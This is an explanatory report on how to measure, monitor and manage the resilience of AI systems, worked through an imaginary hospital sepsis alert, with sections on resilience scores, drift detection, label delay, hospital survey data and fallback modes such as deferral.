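System B is more robust than System A because it loses half as much sensitivity, but less resilient because it never recovers. A buyer who compared the two alerts by testing them with lactate in the wrong unit would choose B.

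The middle column shows how much a delay in noticing the fault matters. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026), a review of energy networks, describes measuring the benefit of an improvement as the area between two resilience curves. For System A, the area between the curves for a 15-day delay and a 5-day delay is 3, which corresponds to 12 patients. The hospital can weigh that figure against the price of better monitoring. The maximum drop, recovery time and recovery rate are the same in both cases, so a hospital that tracked only those would see no benefit from the shorter delay.

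The delay also explains why the classic triangle fits AI poorly. A triangle with a drop of 0.30 and a base of 40 days has an area of 6, or 24 patients, which is 4 too few. The triangle is meant for cases where repair begins at once, as it might after an earthquake, but System A stayed at its lowest point for 15 days before anyone acted.

### Choices that change the score

Recovery time depends on when measurement starts. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, describes it as the time between the lowest point and restoration. System A spent 15 days at its lowest point, so its recovery took 40 days if counted from the start of that period, or 25 if counted from the end. A supplier would presumably quote the shorter figure. The duration of the degraded state, one of the measures in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*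 (2026), avoids this ambiguity. It is 40 days for System A and at least 80 for System B.

The length of the period can even reverse the ranking. Over the first 60 days, System B scores 0.88 and System A 0.85, because A's worst days are already over while B's losses are still building up. A overtakes B on day 67. Over a full year without further disturbances, A would score 0.98 and B 0.82. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest choosing the period according to the average interval between disturbances, so 100 days would suit a hospital that expects three or four disturbances a year. The hospital should choose the period before comparing products.

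The score also compares a system only with its own normal performance. An alert that caught a steady 60% of cases, whatever happened, would score a perfect 1.00. Over 100 days it would miss 160 of 400 patients, while System A, with its bad fortnight and its 0.91, would miss 108. Moskalenko and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to choose a system's settings by a weighted sum of normal performance J and resilience R:

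wJ + (1 − w)R

With equal weights, System A scores 0.86 and the steady alert 0.80. But the weight w is a matter of judgement, and with a low enough w the steady alert would score higher. It seems simpler to report the number of missed patients next to the score.

Finally, sensitivity is only one aspect of performance. In spring 2020, the share of patients who triggered sepsis alerts more than doubled in the US hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied. A sensitivity curve could have stayed flat even as alerts overwhelmed nurses. Energy engineers sometimes plot several curves, such as one for each kind of demand, and a hospital could likewise plot one curve for missed patients and another for false alarms.

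### Does the average hide the worst days?

For 15 days, System A misses half of its septic patients, 30 out of 60, yet it scores 0.91. An alert that ran at a steady 73% for all 100 days would get the same score, as would one that failed completely for almost nine days and worked normally the rest of the time. A critic could fairly say that the score is no guide to safety, because it is the same in all three cases.

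Although all three alerts miss the same number of patients, the score can hide differences that matter, even if every patient counts equally. A patient who arrives on day 25 gets no benefit from the alert's good record in other weeks. A doctor who knew that the alert was missing half of all cases that day would not rely on it, whatever its average. The score also does not reflect whether doctors still had time to help the patients whom the alert missed.

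The usual reply is to add a performance floor and a time limit. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a definition of resilience as the probability that a disturbance causes less than the maximum acceptable loss and that full recovery takes less than the maximum acceptable time. The imaginary hospital has already set both limits, a floor of 60% and a return to near 80% within a day.

System A falls below the floor for 15 days. System B never does, so a hospital that checked only the floor would not notice that B was missing an extra three patients every five days. Only the time limit would reveal the problem. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) draws a similar distinction for radio networks, between an intended level of performance and a lower, minimum required level. In its terms, System A is "recoverable" because it returns to the intended level after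 falling below the minimum. System B does not return to the intended level even after a milder loss, so it would not count as resilient under the paper's definition.

A hospital therefore needs floors and time limits to determine whether a system is acceptable, and the integral score to help compare acceptable systems. Neither A nor B is acceptable under the hospital's limits, and noticing A's fault after 5 days would not change that.

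A time limit also requires a rule for when recovery is complete. In tests of how well a model adapts to a concept shift, Moskalenko and colleagues count the adaptation as successful if performance returns to at least 95% of its earlier level. For the sepsis alert, this threshold is 76%, so the repaired alert, which settled at 78%, would pass. But such tests usually plot performance against the amount of data the model has processed instead of days. A model that needs 200 confirmed sepsis cases to recover may do so in minutes on a researcher's computer, while the hospital, at four cases a day, would need 50 days to collect them.

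### A test on a simulated power grid

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured both robustness and recovery in an AI agent, a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The agent, trained by reinforcement learning, helps run a power grid by recommending remedies when a line is close to overload, such as connecting the lines differently. The test grid was a simulated network with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. They averaged their results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps each, so a full run represents 28 days.

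The disturbances changed only the readings that the agent received, not the grid itself. Random faults imitated broken meters. At each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, one reading dropped to zero or became inaccurate, and it stayed that way for half an hour on average. A "gradient" attacker altered readings by up to 10% at every step, in whatever direction made the agent's best action look least attractive. Earlier research had found that a grid's own checks can't detect changes of that size. A third disturbance was an attacker that had learned by trial and error when and how to interfere.

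Under the mildest random faults, the grid kept running for about 95% as long as it did without disturbances, but under the learned attacker it ran for less than 30% as long. The gradient attacker did little damage, changing fewer than 2 of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for the learned attacker. An agent that can handle random faults or one kind of attack may therefore still fail under another kind of attack.

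The recovery results are harder to interpret. Tjhay and colleagues measured recovery both by reward, which is the simulator's score for running the grid well, and by how closely the grid's state resembled that of an undisturbed grid. For each measure, they counted recovery time from the lowest point to the highest point that followed.

| Disturbance | Recovery time by reward | Recovery time by state of the grid |
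|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% | 527 steps (44 hours) | 331 steps (28 hours) |
| Random faults, 60% | 411 steps (34 hours) | 321 steps (27 hours) |
| Random faults, 100% | 405 steps (34 hours) | 304 steps (25 hours) |
| Gradient attacker | 467 steps (39 hours) | 452 steps (38 hours) |
| Learned attacker | 518 steps (43 hours) | 1,057 steps (88 hours) |

Tjhay and colleagues write that, measured by reward, the gradient attacker causes longer declines and recoveries than random faults do, but their figures contradict this. The mildest random faults cause a slightly longer decline (479 steps against 476) and a clearly longer recovery (527 steps against 467). That recovery is the longest in the experiment by this measure, longer even than the recovery under the learned attacker.

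This odd result probably comes from the definition. If recovery ends at the highest reward after the low point, the measured time includes steps after the agent has returned to normal, and in a run of several thousand steps the lowest and highest rewards can be far apart by chance. In addition, a blackout ends the run, so the recovery times cover only the period before it, and a learned attacker that brings down the grid can appear no more harmful than a faulty meter. The measure based on the state of the grid is more believable, since it shows by far the slowest recovery under the learned attacker.

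"Recovery" here also has a narrower meaning than it does for the sepsis alert. The agent finished its training before the test and learned nothing during it. When false readings led it to a bad action, its later actions steered the grid back to normal, which took about 20 steps, or 100 minutes, in one example. The figures measure how quickly the grid recovers, not how long someone would need to repair the agent. If the sepsis alert starts misreading lactate, it can't recover this way and will keep making the error until someone repairs it.

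### Newer metrics for agents and robots

Engineers who run computer servers have long measured the mean time to recovery. Barak Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts this measure to groups of AI agents built on large language models, which can keep running after their reasoning has gone off course. He divides recovery time into three parts, namely the time to detect the fault, the time to decide on a remedy and the time to carry it out. He then relates the mean recovery time to the mean period of stable work between faults:

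normalised recovery ratio = 1 − (mean time to recovery / mean time between faults)

A ratio near 1 means that the agents recover quickly compared with how often they fail.

The three-part division suits silent failures well, but the formal definition undermines it by measuring recovery time from when the system detects the fault. System A's 15 unnoticed days would therefore not count, and System B would have a perfect record because nobody ever detected its fault.

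In 200 simulated runs, Or found a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds and a mean of 6.73 seconds between faults, which gives a ratio of 0.077. He describes this as stable operation with about 8% of running time spent on recovery. But on his scale, a ratio near 0 means recovery is unstable, and by his formula for uptime, the agents worked normally only about 52% of the time. The delays were simulated, including a human approval that took about 12 seconds, so the experiment shows how to calculate the metric but is not evidence of how real agents typically perform.

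Performance can also recover and then drop again. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) studied an industrial robot that learns from people how to sort objects. He measured how quickly the robot recovered from disturbances, such as darkness that impaired its view of the objects, and how little its performance swung between acceptable and unacceptable levels. In real and simulated experiments, software that helped choose recovery actions shortened the recovery and reduced the swings, but the extra computing increased carbon emissions.

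Steadiness would be worth measuring in a hospital, because staff may stop trusting an alert that repeatedly recovers and then fails again. Rimawi's measure of performance would suit a hospital less well. He counts how often the robot can act without asking a person for help, which for the sepsis alert would mean counting how rarely it asked a doctor to take a second look. The robot asks less often when its confidence in its predictions is high, so a robot that was confident and wrong could appear to perform well.

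### How many tests are enough?

A resilience curve records one system's response to one event. Measuring a system's general capacity to cope requires several curves from different disturbances, as *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out. Chance also affects the results, since a memory fault may hit an important weight or an unimportant one. Moskalenko and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each experiment many times and reporting the median and spread of the scores.

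Statistical verification goes a step further and attaches a guarantee to the result. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often a disturbance would push the alert's integral score below 0.90. Engineers simulate N disturbances, drawn independently at random, and let the system recover from each. They then count the share of runs that scored below 0.90. The true share may be higher than the one they observe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that it is higher by more than η is at most δ if

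N = ln(1/δ) / (2η²)

With η and δ both set to 0.05, N is 600. If 30 of the 600 runs, or 5%, scored below 0.90, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true share was no more than 10%.

Moskalenko and colleagues give a formula that requires far more runs, N = 12 ln(1/δ)/η², or about 14,380 for the same values. It matches the one in Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, whose method they extend. The number is higher partly because this method guards against two mistakes, passing a bad system and failing a good one. Each gets only half of the tolerance η, which quadruples the number of runs to about 2,400. The remaining factor of six comes from a looser inequality and adds no certainty. So 600 runs are enough for a hospital that only wants an upper limit on the failure rate, and about 2,400 are enough for one that wants to guard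 against both mistakes.

Baluta and colleagues regard the fixed formula as wasteful and propose a test that can stop early when the answer is clear. In one of their examples, the limit is 10%, the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and the accepted risk of error is 1%. The fixed formula requires more than 55 million samples, while their test needs 4,246 if the true share is 30%, well above the limit.

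Researchers used the original method to check image classifiers, where each test showed the model one altered picture and took a fraction of a second. In the extended method, each test includes a complete disturbance and recovery. Moskalenko and colleagues noted in 2023 that most published verification covered only robustness and that nobody had yet verified the speed of recovery.

Software can repeat an automatic recovery, such as switching to the version of the alert that ignores lactate, hundreds of times overnight. But most of System A's losses came from the 15 days before a person noticed the fault, and a simulation can't easily reproduce that delay. Running 600 real recoveries of 40 days each, one after another, would take 66 years. The hospital could instead hold monthly drills, but if all twelve in a year succeeded, it could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below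 about 22%.

Even 600 runs cover only the kinds of disturbance the engineers thought to simulate. If they simulated unit changes and server faults, the results would give no assurance about how the system would handle a new virus.

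## How can a hospital tell that an AI system has stopped working properly?

A hospital can watch six signals to tell whether an AI system is failing, but the fastest ones provide the weakest evidence. Software can check incoming data within minutes, but an odd number doesn't show that any patient is worse off. Final diagnoses do show that, but they arrive days or months later. The table gives rough times for the imaginary hospital, where the new lactate unit cuts the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 50%.

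| Signal | What the hospital compares | When the unit change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data-feed checks | Incoming values with simple rules | Minutes to a day |
| Input distributions | Recent patients with earlier ones | About a day |
| Outputs and alert rates | Today's alerts with the usual number | About 3 days |
| Model uncertainty | Unsure predictions with the usual share | Perhaps never |
| Clinicians' overrides | Dismissed alerts with the usual share | Probably never |
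| Confirmed performance | Alerts with final diagnoses | About 15 days |

### Checking the data feed

Before a lactate result reaches the model, software can check that it has the expected unit and a plausible value. It can also count missing results. If the laboratory labels the new unit correctly, the first result after the change sets off an alarm. If the label is wrong or absent, the hospital can still compare the day's median with last month's, where a drop from about 14 to about 1.5 would be easy to see.

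These checks miss errors that leave the numbers plausible, such as a thermometer that reads slightly low. They can also miss partial failures. If only one of the laboratory's five machines switches units, the overall median moves little, so the hospital needs a separate check for each machine. The checks also don't help with a new virus, because every temperature in the feed is correct.

### Testing whether the patients have changed

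A two-sample test compares a batch of recent patients with a batch of earlier ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used such a test on batches of 200 chest X-rays in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*.

The test needs a list of numbers for each patient. For the sepsis alert, the vital signs and blood results would do, while an X-ray has so many pixels that a model first condenses it into a shorter list. The next step is to measure how far apart the two batches are. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a similarity score that is close to 1 for two nearly identical patients and close to 0 for two very different ones:

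MMD² = average similarity among old patients + average similarity among new patients − 2 × average similarity between old and new patients

If the batches are alike, patients resemble the other batch as much as their own, and the result is near zero. With small batches it is never exactly zero, so the test needs an estimate of how large a difference chance alone produces. Badea and colleagues mixed all 400 images, split them at random into two new batches of 200 and measured the difference again. They repeated this 999 times. If b of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. If b = 9, the p-value is 0.01, which is below the usual alarm threshold of 0.05.

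With small batches of patients, a test catches only the largest changes. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI after its release, used another two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to distinguish the patients of two real hospitals by 34 measurements. With 25 patients per batch, a batch from the second hospital scored higher than one from the first 82% of the time, and with 100 or more it always did. But at the alarm threshold fixed beforehand, the test needed 500 patients per batch to catch every batch from the second hospital. A hospital that admits 20 patients a day would take 25 days to collect that many.

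An alarm from such a test doesn't show whether the model still works properly after the change, or what caused the change. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) studies wearable glucose sensors, whose readings can shift because either the device or the patient has changed.

### Alert counts, uncertainty and overrides

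A hospital can count its alerts for free and have the number the same day. Suppose the imaginary hospital's alert normally fires 20 times a day, including false alarms, and the unit change reduces false alarms by the same proportion as correct alerts, leaving 12.5 alerts a day. If daily counts vary only by chance, counting for three days gives the hospital a 90% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of detecting a drop when nothing has changed. Real counts vary more because of quiet weekends and flu seasons, and a drop in alerts may just mean that fewer patients are sick.

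A hospital can't detect a failure by counting alerts if the system always flags the same share of patients. The US veterans' risk score that Kolla and colleagues studied always flags the top tenth, so the number of flagged patients stayed on target even as the share of correct flags fell.

Some models also give a measure of their own uncertainty. Moskalenko and Kharchenko suggest using entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with risk p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It peaks at 1 when the risk is 50%. Moskalenko and Kharchenko set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of entropy in the reference data. Because about one in twenty reference cases exceeds that threshold, a hospital should react to a rise in the share of uncertain cases, not to single cases.

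A model's uncertainty can rise when patients are unfamiliar, but it doesn't reveal the problem when the model is confidently wrong. If the unit change lowers a septic patient's risk score from 50% to 5%, the entropy of the prediction falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the model appears more certain.

Clinicians' reactions have a similar gap, because staff can only override an alert that fires. After the unit change, the imaginary hospital's alert fires less often, and nurses may well be pleased that it is quieter. Complaints can work, as they did at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2020. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends that senior clinicians review clusters of overrides every week or month, along with IT tickets and reports of near misses. But *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) considers complaints and reports of serious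 incidents insufficient on their own, at least for AI that generates text.

### Waiting for confirmed cases

The most direct approach is to compare alerts with final diagnoses, but this is held up by label delay, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. According to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, following patients to a confirmed outcome can take years for some diagnostic models and may require tests that the patients would not otherwise need. For sepsis, ten days is a reasonable assumption, which is long enough for most patients to go home and for staff to assign diagnosis codes to their records.

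The number of confirmed cases a hospital needs depends mostly on how far performance has fallen. Let p₀ be the normal sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the fall, the standard approximation is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a fall from 0.80 to 0.50, the bracket is (0.658 + 0.641)/0.30, or 4.33, which squared gives about 19 cases. The hospital would raise the alarm if the alert had missed at least 7 of the 19. The formula is slightly inaccurate for so few cases, and an exact calculation gives this rule a 7% risk of a false alarm and a 92% chance of detection. At four cases a day, 19 cases take 5 days to collect, and the label delay brings the total to 15 days. By then the alert has missed 18 more patients than it normally would.

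Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.75 takes 589 cases, or 147 days, and the 10-day delay brings this to 157 days. The system misses one extra patient every five days, which adds up to about 31 over that period. A small fall can therefore lead to more missed patients than a large one before the hospital can detect it.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. If the hospital tests every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, provided the tests are independent. If successive tests share some patients, false alarms come in clusters and the chance is lower. Testing at the 0.1% level would reduce the yearly chance to 5%, but detecting the fall to 50% would then take 40 cases, so the alarm would come on day 20 instead of day 15.

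A control chart handles this trade-off better because it adds up evidence from case to case. Several research groups have applied one type, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), to medical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. For the sepsis alert, the score could start at 0, rise by 2 points for every confirmed case the alert missed, and fall by 1 point for every case it caught, but never go below 0. The chart would raise an alarm at 12 points. The two weights roughly match how strongly a miss suggests a sensitivity of 50% rather than 80%, and how strongly a catch suggests the reverse.

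At the normal 80%, five cases add an average of 2 points to the score and subtract 4, so it stays near zero. At 50%, the score rises by an average of half a point per case, and the alarm comes after an average of about 22 cases, or five to six days, plus the label delay. False alarms occur about once in 1,650 cases, or every 13 to 14 months, compared with two or three a year for the weekly test. The chart is still slow to detect a fall to 75%, taking an average of about 96 days plus the label delay.

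A clinical laboratory has used a simpler rule of this kind on the inputs of a working system. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes AI that looks for traces of leukaemia left after treatment. Between May and November 2024, 26 of 874 samples looked unusual enough to trigger an alert. The laboratory would have declared a drift only if at least five samples from one day had deviated in the same direction, which never happened. That threshold is hard to reach because the laboratory handled only about five samples a day on average. The rule should detect a machine that breaks overnight, but it could miss a slow change for a long time.

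### How treatment distorts the evidence

Even confirmed diagnoses can be a misleading measure of the system's accuracy, because its alerts change what happens to patients. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose the imaginary hospital measured the alert's 80% sensitivity while it ran silently, without showing staff anything. Over ten days, 40 patients developed sepsis, and the alert flagged 32 of them. The hospital then switches the alert on, and prompt antibiotics prevent sepsis in 8 of the next 32 patients it correctly flags. The records now show 24 sepsis cases that the alert flagged and 8 that it missed, a sensitivity of 75%, along with 8 apparent false alarms. The alert appears to have got worse because staff acted on it and prevented some cases. If nurses later began to ignore it, the measured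 sensitivity would return to 80%.

Missing diagnoses have the opposite effect and make the alert look better than it is, because a hospital learns the outcome only for patients who were tested. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive-care records to evaluate one hospital's model at three others, where outcomes were known only if a doctor had ordered the relevant blood test. It warns that correcting only for the missing outcomes, or only for differences between the hospitals' patients, can give the wrong answer when both problems are present. In the sepsis example, suppose the alert catches 20 of 40 cases after the unit change and doctors never diagnose 10 of the 20 it misses. The records would show that it caught 20 of 30 cases, or 67%, instead of the true 50%, which would hide much of the failure.

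An alert may also get credit for flagging what the staff already knew. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models were given only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they predicted nearly as well as published models that used the full record. If 12 of the sepsis alert's 32 correct flags came after a doctor had started antibiotics, the alert gave useful warning in only 20 of 40 cases.

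A hospital can fix part of this by having doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients who triggered no alert, without knowing whether an alert fired. This finds missed cases slowly. With 100 patients and two missed cases a day after the unit change, reviewers would read about 50 records to find one. Reviewing records doesn't solve the problem of prevented cases, which would require a comparison group of patients whose alerts stay hidden. Such a group is hard to justify once staff believe that the alert saves lives.

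### Does a change in inputs predict lost performance?

Confirmed outcomes are slow to arrive and easily distorted, but input tests may not be an adequate substitute. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports on a model for detecting 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto. The researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, applying the MMD test to condensed images and model outputs together. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, but the model's AUC hardly changed.

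Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance alone isn't enough, because it misses changes in the data. The result could also mean that the test raised an alarm over a change that did not harm measured performance. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a stable AUC doesn't show that the model handled the new disease safely. The "correct" answers came from a program that read radiologists' reports, which the pandemic may have affected too.

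In further experiments, Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images per batch, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. With 500 images per batch, it missed even the largest increase in the share of men. The researchers could not explain why increases in some groups were so much easier to detect than in others.

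Input tests can nevertheless help keep performance figures accurate by detecting changes in the patient mix. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks the alerts of 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, the false-alert rate is 9%. If the patient mix then shifts to 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19% (Kore and colleagues give 23%, which does not follow from their counts), but a hospital that keeps its old sampling plan still measures 9%.

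Data can change without making an AI system perform worse. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model that recognises tumours in tissue images. Although the images changed a great deal, the model's scores for healthy and cancerous tissue stayed well apart, and its performance did not meaningfully drop. The study recommends watching instead for a fall in the model's confidence, which often accompanies a loss of performance. This method would miss a model that becomes confidently wrong, as the sepsis alert did.

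Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness, and ran two public models on them. Tests on the models' internal summaries of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and tests on their outputs did so in 52%. In a control experiment, they changed the internal summaries without changing any output. Tests on the summaries still raised an alarm all six times, while tests on the outputs never did.

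They then used each signal to predict how much worse the models' risk estimates would become, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. The shift in the average output predicted this with a typical error of 0.007, about half the error of guessing the average harm. The internal summaries did no better than that guess. For losses in AUC, however, the internal summaries gave the best predictions, and the shift in the average output did worse than the guess.

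The alterations were artificial and both models were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set. But the control experiment gave the same result with two better models, so weak models are unlikely to explain that result. In the veterans' study, which used real hospital data, the changed inputs also did not seem to explain the decline.

A shift in inputs is therefore a poor predictor of lost performance. It is worth investigating, but it does not show whether patients are at risk, or how many. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift tests for raising alarms over harmless changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, finds that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance.

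Monitoring a model's outputs detects some kinds of harm better than monitoring its inputs, but no method that uses only inputs and outputs can catch everything. In a concept shift, the same measurements begin to indicate a different risk. The inputs can look exactly as they did before, and a fixed model then produces the same outputs, so the hospital can detect the change only by checking patient outcomes.

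Monitoring without labels works as a trigger for a closer look, which is how Kore and colleagues propose to use it. Suppose the drop in alerts worries staff at the imaginary hospital on day 3, and doctors then review each new sepsis case within a day instead of waiting for the coded records. The hospital would have its 19 confirmed cases by about day 9 rather than day 15, and would miss about 7 fewer patients.

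### Language models

A sepsis alert is either right or wrong about each patient, but an AI-generated discharge summary can be accurate and still omit the most important fact. The US-based Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that reviewers have to judge such text for accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, and that the usual metrics do not transfer well. It suggests structured review by clinicians for now and expects every team to specify how it will monitor its tool.

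Review takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. If a new version of the model omits a drug allergy from 2% of summaries, doctors have to read 149 summaries for a 95% chance of seeing even one omission. At five minutes each, that is more than 12 hours of work. A second language model could do the reading, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so doctors would still have to check a sample of its results.

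Running the same test cases every week is cheaper and can reveal that a supplier has changed the model, but it won't catch every decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* lists outdated knowledge among the reasons language models get worse. When a treatment guideline changes, an unchanged model keeps giving the same answers, some of which are now wrong. The weekly test will detect these errors only if somebody has updated the answer key.

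Better records would make failures easier to detect. *A global log for medical AI* proposes that AI tools record each use in a common format, MedLog, which links the output to what staff did next. In San Diego, records from a language model made it possible to check whether its error patterns differed between groups of patients, since an overall error rate could hide such differences. But doctors' later actions are imperfect evidence of whether the output was right, because a doctor who signs a summary without reading it leaves the same record as one who has checked every line.

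### How many hospitals monitor their AI?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they monitor it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed answers from 1,587 such hospitals. In 2024, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some models after introducing them, including 58% that did so for most or all. Another 18% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that reported doing nothing. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, also report 58%, but they used the same survey, so their figure doesn't independently confirm the first.

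These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals check their AI systems. They are self-reported, only about half of the hospitals responded, and a single evaluation after launch counts the same as a daily check. Nearly a fifth of respondents did not know the answer, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Suppliers seem to do less. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

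A small survey suggests that testing before launch is more common. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of 25 health-system executives said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before using them, using methods ranging from formal test cases to limited pilots.

The survey's monitoring questions covered only predictive AI, and hospitals have since adopted language models quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was software that drafts clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and 34% of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries.

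A small hospital that sees one sepsis case a day would need more than a year and a half to collect the 589 cases required to detect a fall to 75%, however carefully it monitored the model. Ten such hospitals using the same model could pool their cases and have enough in two months, if the fall affected all of them. But *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that organisations keep their data in separate systems, which may limit monitoring across institutions.

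## What should an AI system do while it is impaired?

An impaired AI system should switch to a less capable mode that its owners chose and tested beforehand, because an engineer who improvises a substitute during a failure can't know how many patients it will miss. This approach is called graceful degradation, and Moskalenko and Kharchenko describe each reduced mode as an acceptable compromise between functionality, performance and cost.

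### A ladder for the sepsis alert

The imaginary hospital could write its plan as a ladder of five modes.

| Mode | Trigger | Person in charge | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | All checks pass | Head of the sepsis team | Not needed |
| Warning shown with every score | The number of alerts is unusual for three days | Engineer on call | The engineer fixes the cause or shows that it is harmless |
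| Uncertain cases deferred to a doctor | The share of uncertain scores doubles | Duty doctor | The share returns to normal and a sample of scores proves accurate |
| Simple score in place of the model | Lactate fails a unit check, or the alert misses 7 of 19 confirmed cases | Engineer on call | The repaired model passes a test on recent patients |
| Off, with nurses using the paper checklist | Vital signs stop arriving, or nurses can't keep up with the alerts | Senior doctor on duty | The doctor and the engineer agree to restart |

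The simple score adds up points for temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. Like the fallback in the earlier example, it ignores lactate and catches 70% of cases.

The hospital can skip steps on the ladder. After the change of lactate units, adding a warning would still leave the alert catching only 50% of cases. Deferral would hardly help either, because the wrong unit turns many uncertain scores into confidently low ones. The hospital should therefore switch the alert straight to the simple score. With a new virus, the measurements are correct but the patients are unfamiliar, so deferral makes more sense.

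Turning the alert off is acceptable only because the checklist finds 60% of cases, which just meets the hospital's minimum.

### Coarser answers, simpler models and spare models

A system can give a coarser answer when it can no longer support a precise one. A model that normally names one of seven skin conditions could report only whether a spot looks suspicious.

Conformal prediction is a more formal version of this idea, in which the system lists several plausible diagnoses instead of one. Engineers run the model on cases with known diagnoses and record the probability it gave to each correct diagnosis. If that probability was at least 15% in 90% of the cases, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The list will contain the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time if new patients resemble the earlier ones. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on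 the confidence of medical AI, cites research showing that this guarantee weakens when clinical data shift.

The system can also switch to a simpler model. Moskalenko and Kharchenko argue that simple models are generally less sensitive to disturbances in the data, though their predictions are coarser. For the sepsis alert, it matters more that the simple score doesn't use lactate, because a score that did would fail along with the model.

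Engineers can also run several models side by side. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a model from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The model uses ultrasound images of nodules (lumps) in the thyroid gland to advise whether a patient needs a biopsy. Together, the five copies wrongly advised against a biopsy for about 5 of the 3,574 cancers in the data (0.14%), compared with about 9 (0.26%) for a single copy. This is a small gain for five times the computing. All five copies learned from the same images, so they probably make most of the same mistakes.

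### Deferring uncertain cases

In deferral, the system passes a case to a person instead of answering it. Usually, the system answers only if its confidence reaches a set threshold. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on fast decision models, distinguishes this from abstention, in which "I don't know" is one of the answers the model can choose. A hospital can change a deferral threshold at any time, but a model has to learn when to abstain.

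Two figures describe how a deferral rule performs:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error rate on the cases kept = wrong answers / cases answered

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports on models that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. They were right about 96.3% of the time when they answered every case, and 98.0% of the time when they deferred the least certain 5%. In a hospital with 2,000 images a day, such a model would make 74 errors if it answered every case. With deferral, it would answer 1,900 and get 38 wrong. The 100 images sent to a radiologist would include the other 36 errors, so the radiologist would read fewer than three images for each error caught.

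The best threshold for deferring depends on how much worse an error is than a needless review. If one error is as bad as 20 needless reviews, the system should defer whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 20, that is, when its confidence is below 95%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that a threshold can work poorly if the model's confidence scores don't match how often it is right.

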